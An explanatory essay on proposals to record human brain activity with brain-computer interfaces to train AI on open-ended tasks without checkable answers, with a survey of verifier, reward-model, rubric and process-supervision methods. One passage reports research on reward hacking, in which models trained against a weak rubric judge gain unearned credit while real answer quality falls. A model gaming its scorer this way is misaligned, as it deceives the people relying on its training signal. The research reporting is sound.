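# Recording human thought with brain-computer interfaces to train AI where answers are hard to check

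## The proposal and the background it needs

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and passes it to a computer. Implanted BCIs are mostly medical aids. The Transmitter's *Building brain-computer interfaces at a neurotech company* (2026), for instance, describes Spencer Kellis's work at Blackrock Neurotech, where he develops devices that help people with brain and spinal cord conditions communicate and move. A handful of researchers and essayists have instead proposed recording people's brains while they think, and training AI systems on the recordings alongside the text that people write.

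The appeal is greatest for open-ended tasks, which have no easy and reliable way to check an answer. A machine can check a mathematical proof or run a program against its tests, and a model can learn a great deal from many such results. Nobody has a comparable check for an essay or a research plan, so a model has to learn these tasks largely from what people have written, and people write down their conclusions far more often than how they reached them.

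Suppose a malaria researcher can fund one of three projects: a new drug target, a cheaper diagnostic test, or a field study of drug resistance. For a week she favours the drug target. Then a pilot result starts to bother her and she leans towards the field study, until she remembers that the last one failed in the rainy season. She finally chooses the diagnostic test, without much confidence. Two years later, her paper opens with a sentence on why malaria needs better diagnostics. Readers can see what she chose, but there is no record of the options she dropped, her doubt about the pilot result or her changes of mind, which made up most of her thinking.

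Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, puts the general claim in simple notation. B(t) is the activity of the researcher's brain over time, and A(t) is her observable actions, including writing. Since her voluntary actions all originate in her brain, A(t) is a kind of projection of B(t), with a great deal filtered out. A recording gives B\*(t), an incomplete and noisy approximation of B(t). Donoso concedes that it would make little sense to use B\*(t) merely to reconstruct her text, which is already available and far cheaper. The proposal needs B\*(t) to contain something that A(t) lacks and that is useful to a model. The first condition could hold without the second, since a scanner might pick up plenty that never reaches the page, such as the researcher's hunger or irritation, and none of it would help a model choose between malaria projects.

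### How a language model is made

Donoso describes the usual recipe as three steps. The first and largest is pretraining. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. During pretraining, it goes through a vast body of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Everything the model learns at this stage comes from text that somebody chose to keep, such as the malaria researcher's paper.

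The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write examples of good answers to the kinds of request the model will receive, and the model trains on them in much the same way, so that it learns to respond to a question instead of continuing it. If the researcher wrote a demonstration called "how to choose a project", she would probably make the events tidier than they were.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. Each answer gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a proof or a program, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether the answer is correct. For most other tasks, developers ask people to compare or rate a limited number of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the far larger number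 of answers that no person will see. Its scores can only be as good as the judgements it learned from. When a rater prefers one research plan to another, the data record only her preference and none of the thinking that led to it.

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A record of such steps, whether from a model or a person, is called a reasoning trace. In process supervision, developers give feedback on each step instead of only on the final answer. This requires a person or system that can tell good steps from bad ones.

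### What the devices measure

"BCI" here covers laboratory scanners as well as wearable and implanted devices, and only their ability to read the brain matters.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensitive magnetometers to measure the magnetic fields this activity produces. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, an indirect sign of which regions are active, while the person lies still in a scanner. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical activity through electrodes placed directly on the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Electrodes inserted into the cortex can pick up the activity of single neurons.

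The last two require surgery, so in practice they are limited to patients who have a medical reason for it. All five need a decoder, itself a trained model, to turn a recording into a sentence, a label or a score, and the decoder's mistakes end up in the data it produces. The equipment is needed only while the AI system is being trained. Donoso's scheme, for example, assumes that all the recording happens before anyone uses the finished model.

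### Where the idea came from

Small academic experiments came before any general proposal. Donoso cites 2010 work by Iturrate and colleagues that used reward and error signals from EEG to guide a learning system in robotics, and a study by Fong and colleagues that used fMRI recordings to improve an object-recognition program. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gathered research of this kind into a general proposal in *WBE and DRL* (2018), and credited a Reddit commenter called starspawn0 with identifying the approach about a year earlier in a post, "A possible unexpected path to strong AI (AGI)". People who discussed artificial minds at the time tended to assume they would come either from training a network from scratch or from whole brain emulation, in which a brain is scanned in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Gwern proposed a middle route, in which brain data would constrain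 a deep learning network that still learned mostly in the usual way.

The proposal targeted human brains in general rather than any one person's. In one version, experimenters record the brain activity of many people looking at a set of images. They then adjust the network so that its internal activity moves closer to one person's recordings, and repeat with the next person's. Gwern hoped the network would generalise more like humans do, from fewer examples. He also suggests using brain activity itself as the reward where explicit labels are hard to get, and mentions moral judgements and feelings of safety or fairness. This is the closest the essay comes to the malaria researcher's problem. Most of its examples involve pictures, music, driving and games.

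Readers on Reddit were interested, but not all were persuaded. One thought that models of this sort reproduced brain activity too inaccurately to do any hard thinking about new problems, and doubted that better imaging would change that. Gwern replied that the approach had received orders of magnitude less effort than the standard ones, and compared it to deep learning in 2008.

In a later comment, Gwern raised a more serious problem, citing a reanalysis by Li and colleagues (2018) of work by Spampinato and colleagues, who had reported recognising from EEG what kind of picture a person was looking at. Spampinato's team had shown all the pictures of one kind together in a block, and the test trials came from the same blocks as the training trials. Because EEG signals drift over time, a classifier could succeed by recognising the block. The method failed when the kinds of picture were mixed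 at random. Gwern still thought the idea was sound, but that the results in some of the papers on the essay's reading list might not be real. Donoso's paper, eight years later, cites the Spampinato study as foundational.

By 2021 the idea had reached people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* discusses a post from that year that sorted the possible uses of BCIs into enhancing human intelligence, merging humans with AI, and aiding alignment. Only the last is about training data. The aim was to give a system more information about what people value, and perhaps about how they think, than their words and choices carry. A commenter on *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* rejected the premise, arguing that alignment is hard because nobody knows how to aim an AI's cognition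 at anything, not because models fail to grasp human values. If that is right, better data about values helps with the easier part of the problem.

People sometimes confuse Gwern's proposal with a more radical version. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* (emulated minds) proposes training networks on data from brain implants to make near-copies of the people recorded, so those people should be kind and not psychopaths. Gwern had explicitly set aside the aim of making such copies.

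*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), was the first long treatment of the idea by neuroscientists. They note that behaviour doesn't always reveal the process behind it, so a system can imitate people by using shortcuts and then fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Brain data might supply the missing process, and they call using it this way "brain-informed process supervision". They think it most promising for tasks that are hard to label, such as moral judgement and long-term decisions, for things people do well but can't explain, and for complex reasoning and planning, where the process itself is what one wants to teach. The malaria researcher's choice fits most of these descriptions. Their motive is safety, and they prefer approaches that improve it without drastically increasing what AI systems can do.

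One of the fifteen is Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research. Patel raised the subject in a December 2025 podcast interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and Marblestone said he thought he had first seen the idea in a blog post by Gwern. He explained it using an image classifier that learns to recognise cats and dogs. Such a classifier normally learns from a one-word label, but it could also be trained to predict the pattern of activity in a person's brain when that person sees the same picture. The extra task might push the network to represent cats and dogs more as people do, and so to generalise better. Marblestone distinguished this from distilling a brain, which means copying its workings into a network, and said there was no perfect proposal for doing that. He thinks the order in which technologies arrived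 has limited the supply of brain data, and that if "every iPhone was also a brain scanner", developers would already be training AI on brain signals. He presented the benefits as questions and possibilities, and did not claim that recordings would capture how anyone reasons.

Donoso's paper of January 2026 is the most direct statement of the proposal as it applies to today's large models. Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, wants to use brain data to make up for models' weaknesses in perception, alignment with human values, reasoning and planning, and forming coherent concepts, and regards this as a possible step towards artificial general intelligence and even beyond. The paper reports no experiments but proposes two methods. One adds brain signals to the human ratings used in reinforcement learning, and the other adds them to feedback on reasoning steps. An apparent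 sequel, *Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models*, suggests starting with simple, narrow reasoning experiments and working up to open-ended ones.

The difference in aims affects what would count as success. If recordings made a model much better at picking research projects, that would achieve the aim of Donoso's paper, but Mineault and colleagues would have to ask whether the model's capability had improved more than its safety.

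### Transcripts, reactions and training targets

The phrase "training AI on human thought" can mean at least three things, and the literature slides between them.

People who first hear about the proposal probably imagine a transcript. The malaria researcher thinks her problem through while a BCI records her, and a decoder turns the recording into text such as "the pilot looks wrong, so the drug target is risky, so what about the field study." Developers could train on this reasoning trace as they would on any other text. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports on Conduit, a San Francisco start-up whose recordings might one day be used to build such a decoder. Conduit says it has collected about 10,000 hours of non-invasive recordings from thousands of people to train thought-to-text models. Its goal is to decode meaning from brain activity, and teaching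 AI systems to reason would be a further step. A transcript doesn't strictly require a BCI. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* proposes that alignment researchers record their work as training data by ordinary means.

Recording a reaction is different, because a model does the reasoning and the researcher reads it. The model argues for the field study, and when she reaches the sentence about recruiting villages in August, her brain activity shows surprise, doubt or the detection of an error. A decoder has to extract only a score from this evaluative signal, which is much easier than extracting a sentence, and the score can go into a reward model. Thorsten Zander of Brandenburg University of Technology, the guest on the podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for devices that read a user's mental state in this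 way. Both of Donoso's methods also record reactions, including the one misleadingly named "chain of thought from human brain". In that method the experimenter shows a person a reasoning step and records her response. This yields a judgement on the model's chain of thought but does not record the person's own, including the options she would have raised and dropped unprompted.

When a recording is used as a training target, the model learns to predict the brain activity itself, as a long list of numbers, and nobody has to translate it. Marblestone's example works this way. The main case is brain-tuning, in which researchers fine-tune a model so that its internal activity better predicts recorded brain activity. Mineault and colleagues describe work that used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Those people were understanding speech, not solving problems or choosing between research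 directions.

Two uses of the term "process supervision" add to the confusion. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to matching a model's internal representations to brain activity, because this guides how the model computes as well as what it predicts. In work on reasoning, the term means feedback on each written step. A brain-tuned speech model has received only the first kind of supervision, and its improvement on a speech task is not evidence that a decoder could recover the options the malaria researcher discarded.

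Some schemes mix the kinds. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a language model to generate "hidden brain tokens", which stand in for the brain states of a person working on a difficult problem, and then to use them in writing its text. The recording is a training target, as in brain-tuning, but it comes from someone who is reasoning. The malaria researcher would have to be recorded during the two weeks in which she made up her mind, and Donoso points out that reasoning about complex problems can take hours or days, which is longer than a scanning session.

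## Why tasks without a checkable answer are hard to train on

Recording people while they think would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense only for tasks where cheaper training signals fall short. Those signals are enough for tasks with a verifier. Models learn such tasks very well, and how they learn them shows what other tasks lack.

### Learning from answers a machine can mark

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for which developers collect questions whose answers a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main sources: mathematics and formal logic, where software checks a formula or a proof; code, which must pass tests; factual questions with answers in a database; and games with a winner.

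Suppose the question is what share of villagers who test positive for malaria have it. In the village, 2% of people are infected, and the test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 27%. The model writes eight answers, each with its own chain of thought, and they differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier checks only the final figure in each answer, not the reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches 27% and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight match, the average reward is 0.25, and each answer's advantage is its own reward minus that average.

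| Answers | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation (0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two that pass | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| The six that fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the words of the two passing answers become more probable and those of the other six less so, in proportion to the advantage. The last column shows the extra step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives GRPO as the prominent example of the method. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from where it started. After thousands of questions, the model gets more of them right without anyone having to write solutions for it to copy.

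If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens in about 10% of groups of eight when the model solves a problem one time in four, and in 92% when it solves it one time in a hundred. This is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLVR as a problem of exploration, in which the rewards are accurate but may be very rare.

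The verifier can also pass flawed work. A program may pass because its tests missed the case in which it breaks, and a correct answer of 27% earns full marks even if two mistakes cancelled out. Still, developers can write more tests, and it's usually clear what a better test would look like.

### Taking the verifier away

A malaria researcher asks a model which of her three projects to fund, and it writes eight recommendations. To grade them by their results, somebody would have to run the projects, wait years, and work out whether the drug target failed because it was a bad choice or because of bad luck. She has the money for only one project, so she will never see how the other two would have gone.

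*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the difficulty using a quality function Q(x, y), which gives the worth of answer y to request x. Q is the real objective, but open-ended tasks have no verifier for it. The training algorithm can still calculate advantages from any score, whether or not that score has much to do with Q.

Suppose two of the eight recommendations are good, and an unreliable scorer passes both of them along with two bad ones that sound confident. The average reward is 0.5, and the four that passed each get an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces the bad advice as much as the good. If sounding confident is easier to learn than giving good advice, the next eight recommendations will sound more confident, and the scorer will pass more of them. Random scoring errors would mostly average out over many questions, but the model can learn to produce whatever a consistent error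 rewards.

### Does ease of checking predict progress?

In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

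The question about the village meets the first four, and averaging over many attempts supplies a rough version of the fifth. The choice between projects meets none of them. Wei gives the similar example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key for an exam. An answer key for the malaria researcher's choice would require the results of the research, so nobody could write it beforehand.

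Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there is no comparable record of slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks. As Wei notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify was unlikely to become popular.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same claim later that year. O'Reilly quotes him as saying that verifiability is "what's driving the 'jagged' frontier of progress in LLMs", meaning that large language models are very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. In his account, a model needs to be able to practise by starting again, making many attempts efficiently and getting a score each time. A model couldn't practise the malaria researcher's task this way, because a rainy season can't be repeated.

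Karpathy has since added a second explanation. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he attributes the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to what the developers chose to put in the training data. Labs naturally choose tasks they can score, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is bad at a task because nobody can check the answers or because nobody has tried very hard to train it. He also thinks AI will eventually automate everything, and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated. If so, the need for brain recordings might be real but temporary.

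Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores each one automatically and keeps refining them. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A computer can check any attempt quickly and rank it by size, so the problem has all five of Wei's properties. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of that kind within a few years.

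On the other side, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Their best evidence is an experiment all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from papers that two teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The people who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

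The agents did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The ideas were not the main problem, since the agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. But they dropped these directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of the six days and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard. A rerun of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software failed in nearly all the same ways.

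These failures are in the part of the work that the malaria researcher did in her head. She too had a discouraging early result and changed her mind, but she weighed the pilot against what she remembered of the last field study, and she was willing to abandon a favourite idea after a week.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on an early idea. The experiment also covered only one point in time, so it supports the existence of a chasm but can't show that the chasm is growing. That would require repeating the test on later models,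 which the team plans to do.

The length or messiness of the work doesn't explain the failures. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. The job was messy, and the agent misplaced credentials, but it had a clear finish because anyone could check whether the app was in the store.

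The gap matters more when more of the work is open-ended. If judgement calls take up half the time on a research project, making everything else a hundred times faster doesn't quite double the overall speed.

### Substitutes for a verifier

To train models on open-ended tasks, developers use scores that are less reliable than a verifier's, and each kind of score fails in a different way.

**Human preferences.** A reward model r learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. It usually assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, if A scores one point higher than B, a rater has a 73% chance of preferring A. Reinforcement learning then works much as it does with a verifier, except that the reward model scores the answers.

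Training with a reward model works well for conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 chat requests with a ready-made reward model. Its win rate rose from 4.3% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent.

Reward models typically fail by picking up on superficial features that raters happen to like. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) list length, formatting and the quirks of individual raters, and add that the method needs many comparisons. Yin and colleagues' model wrote longer answers after training, but length can't explain the whole gain, because most of the model's lead over one trained only on mathematics remained on a second benchmark that discounts length and formatting.

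Choosing the better of two research plans is harder than choosing the better of two chat replies. A rater can see which plan is better written, but it may take years to find out which plan is better.

**Model judges.** People are slow to score answers, so developers often ask another language model to do it, typically on a scale from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this method to train the model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The model got 23.9% when trained on the judge's unaided scores and 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. Much of the unaided judge's weakness was therefore that it didn't know what a good answer contained, and nobody has a reference answer for the malaria researcher's decision.

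Judges also differ widely in how leniently they score answers. When Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, re-mark their chat-trained model's answers, the model's win rate fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, apart from one near-tie, so the scores are good enough for comparing models. Training needs more reliable scores, because over thousands of attempts the model can learn which bad answers a particular judge accepts.

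**Rubrics.** A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria for each request. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In a rubric for the malaria researcher, comparing all three projects might be essential, planning around the rainy season important and including a budget optional. A plan that compared the projects and included a budget but didn't account for the rainy season would score 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65.

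In the medical experiment, rubrics raised the HealthBench score to 35.9%. The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single overall mark. A language model wrote those rubrics from reference answers, and they worked about as well as rubrics written by people (34.8%). When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score dropped to 32.0%. In the paper's main comparison, the same model assigned the rewards and graded the final test, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that model tends to score highly.

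A later study from the same company, Scale AI, tested for this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one judge to set the rewards and a panel of three stronger models to check its decisions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the model had newly received credit for and measured how much of that credit all three panel models rejected. With a weak judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The unearned credit often went to answers that did only one of the two things a criterion asked for, or that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. On HealthBench, the medical model's score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the reward kept rising.

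With a stronger judge, the share of unearned credit stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. But the stronger judge also exposed a second problem that better judging can't fix. When comparing answers from before and after medical training, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests if it used the rubrics, but the same kind of judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

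Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors it should avoid. Listing what belongs in a good answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. They present the link as a correlation. Their panel also consists of models, although its members agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

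This is a serious weakness for research planning. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a 2025 paper, does apply rubrics to research plans. Its instructions tell the model to allow for constraints and confounding factors, and to explain how it would carry out each step and why. Mahmoud and colleagues cite it for the concern that gains a model makes by grading itself may not hold up when a stronger judge does the grading. Somebody also still has to think of the criteria. The malaria researcher remembered the rainy season because she had lived through a failed study, and a rubric writer who hadn't might well leave it out.

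The methods above can score a finished answer without looking at how the model got there. **Process supervision** gives feedback on each step, so it can show where a mistake occurred. In the village question, a rater could approve the calculation that 1.8% of villagers are infected and test positive, then mark the next line wrong because it leaves out the healthy people who also test positive.

The best-known result is from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained one reward model on judgements of individual steps and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of competition problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers.

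Steps in a research decision are much harder to mark than steps in mathematics, which are usually right or wrong. The malaria researcher spent a week favouring the drug target, which led nowhere, and a rater going line by line might have marked it down. But that week may have been what made her examine the pilot closely. Step scores also usually come from a learned model, so the system being trained can learn to write steps that only look sound.

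Kirgis and colleagues' agents had something like this feedback while they worked. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, and the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. The agents weren't trained on this feedback, so their case doesn't show that process supervision would fail. But it suggests that they had enough criticism and lacked good ideas about what to do next. A score doesn't supply those ideas, whether it comes from a rater or from brain activity.

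Some researchers turn an open-ended task into one that a program can mark. *From RLVR to RLSVR* does this with a game in which one player is secretly a spy. The players produce text and then vote on who the spy is. Because the program assigned the role, it can check the votes and, without a judge, reward players for spotting the spy or for avoiding suspicion. The program verifies the spy's identity rather than the quality of the text, so the method depends on good writing helping players win.

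Another approach is to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) criticizes earlier work of this kind for using reference answers of about ten words, far shorter than an essay or a research plan. Longer reference answers are also hard to use, because two good plans for malaria research might have hardly a sentence in common.

### How far training on checkable tasks carries over

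These difficulties would matter little if a model that practised enough mathematics also became good at choosing research projects. In the most useful test of that idea, Yin and colleagues varied the kind of question and the kind of reward separately, whereas earlier comparisons had changed both at once. They used 5,000 questions and the same training recipe each time. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent. The first two benchmarks test mathematics and code, and the last two test open-ended conversation.

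| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

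Training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this gain may have come simply from practice at answering, because the starting model had not been trained to answer requests.

The gains then stopped, and more checkable questions did not make up for leaving out uncheckable ones. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Training on chat, however, transferred almost completely to mathematics. The chat-trained model was never given a correct answer, but it came within a point of the mathematics-trained model on MATH500. A larger model, with 8 billion adjustable values instead of 4 billion, showed the same pattern.

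The comparison may favor chat training somewhat. Its reward model learned from human preferences, and the benchmarks use judges meant to approximate those preferences, so the two may share biases. The gap shrank but didn't close when Gemini was the judge.

These results both support and weaken the case for recording brains. They confirm that verifiers alone leave a gap, but they also show that an ordinary reward model fills much of it, at least in conversation, after about three hours of training on eight graphics cards. Any brain-based signal would have to improve on that.

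Conversation is also one of the easier kinds of open-ended work. Yin and colleagues tested single replies and left long tasks to future work. The closest evidence on long tasks comes from the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who chose Opus 4.8, a commercial model, because it did best in their trial runs. Commercial developers often combine verifiers with reward models. The model could already write the code and suggest sensible hypotheses, but it gave up on the good ones after a few hours.

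## What a record of thought could add, and whether it can replace a check

The case for training on recorded thought rests on four premises:

1. People write a limited amount of text, and AI developers have already used much of it.
2. That text leaves out most of the thinking that produced it.
3. The missing thinking contains what a model needs for tasks where nobody can check the answer.
4. A BCI can record enough of this thinking to be useful.

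If all four premises are true, recordings should make models better at decisions like the malaria researcher's. But the argument depends most on the third premise, which has the fewest defenders.

### Who holds which premise

Donoso holds the first two premises. Donoso separates data that devices record without human interpretation, such as photographs and genome sequences, from data that people create on purpose, such as text, code and labels. Developers can get more photographs by buying more cameras, but more text takes more human effort, so Donoso expects the supply of human-made data to limit future models. On the second premise, Csaky argues in *Foundational Human Modeling* that brain recordings show intermediate steps that often cause a person's behaviour and are hard to infer from the behaviour alone. Csaky treats the recordings as privileged information, which is data that is available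 while a model is trained but not when it is used.

Mineault and colleagues come closest to the third premise, because they are interested in long-term decisions and other tasks that are hard to label. *WBE and DRL* touches on it by suggesting that brain activity could serve as a reward for moral judgements. Donoso argues more generally that any human ability that models lack must exist somewhere in the brain. That is true, but the ability may not show up in a recording.

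Companies mostly defend the fourth premise, and they have other uses in mind. Conduit wants to turn thoughts into text. Zander Labs' *Neuroadaptive AI* (2025) describes decoding people's mental states so that machines can adapt to them. In the Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, the company's co-founder argues that continuous neural feedback could train AI much better than human ratings do. He also explains why such feedback is very different from reading someone's inner monologue, so his work supports recording reactions more than recording transcripts.

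Even Marblestone, who knows both subjects, discussed brain data and automatic checking separately in his interview with Patel. He talked about predicting brain activity as an extra training task. Later he said that Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, makes mathematics a perfect task for reinforcement learning. Neither he nor Patel presented brain data as a solution for subjects that lack such a checker. The full argument therefore has to be assembled from parts that different people put forward for different reasons.

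### Is human text running out?

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later it estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The earlier date has passed and models are still improving. Developers can train on the same text more than once, or use synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Reinforcement learning with a verifier also produces new training data, because each attempt at a problem is new text that the verifier can grade reliably.

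Synthetic data can lead to model collapse, in which unusual ideas and phrasings gradually disappear because each model learns only from the previous model's output. Donoso cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) on this to support the view that human-made data will be the bottleneck. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy says model collapse prevents language models from learning the way humans do. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping human text in the training data and removing bad synthetic examples.

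A verifier makes it easy to discard bad mathematics, but another model usually has to filter synthetic research plans, with all the weaknesses of model judges. Text that shows good judgement on questions nobody can mark is therefore scarce.

Brain recordings would add almost nothing to the overall quantity of text. If the people in Conduit's 10,000 hours of sessions had typed without a break at 40 words a minute, they would have produced 24 million words, about a ten-millionth of Epoch's estimate. To make a difference, an hour of recording would have to improve a model far more than an hour of writing does.

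Conduit's sessions also don't aim to capture the thinking that people leave out. According to Tom's Hardware, participants sit in a booth for two hours and chat freely with a language model, and the company tries to decode what they mean in the seconds before they speak or type. If this works, it will mostly recover what the participants were about to express anyway.

### How much does a BCI add in thirty minutes?

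Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has suggested estimating how much meaningful data a person wearing a BCI produces in 30 minutes compared with someone just typing.

Suppose the malaria researcher spends half an hour writing about her three projects. At 40 words a minute, she types 1,200 words, or about 7,200 characters with spaces. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is predictable, so each character carries few bits. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, which puts her text at about 7 to 11 kilobits.

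She is also wearing an EEG cap with 64 electrodes. The device measures the signal at each electrode 256 times a second and stores every measurement as a 16-bit number:

64 × 256 × 16 × 1,800 seconds ≈ 472 million bits

The recording is about 65,000 times as large as the text, but the file would be just as big if the cap picked up no brain activity at all. Much of what the electrodes pick up comes from muscles, eye movements and nearby equipment, and neighbouring electrodes record much the same signal. Much of the brain activity itself reflects sitting upright, looking at a screen and hearing traffic.

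Information theory gives a more realistic ceiling. A simple noisy channel can carry at most W log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second, where W is its bandwidth and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. Suppose, for illustration, that activity related to her decision has 1% of the power of everything else in the recording. At 256 measurements a second, W is 128 hertz, so each electrode could carry up to 1.8 bits a second. If all 64 electrodes were independent, together they could carry up to 118 bits a second, or 212 kilobits in half an hour. That is less than 0.1% of the file's size, and overlap between electrodes would probably reduce it further.

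Better AI can't recover information that a recording didn't capture. Paradromics' *Why AI can’t overcome low-resolution BCI data* compares the problem to picking out one voice in a crowded stadium from a petrol station across the street. Paradromics makes implants and so has an interest in making this argument, but the point follows from a theorem that processing a recording cannot increase the information it holds about what was recorded.

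Another estimate starts from what people do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the lower figure is an average over activities such as typing, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube, and that the higher one comes from the six million cone cells in one eye, at about 270 bits a second each.

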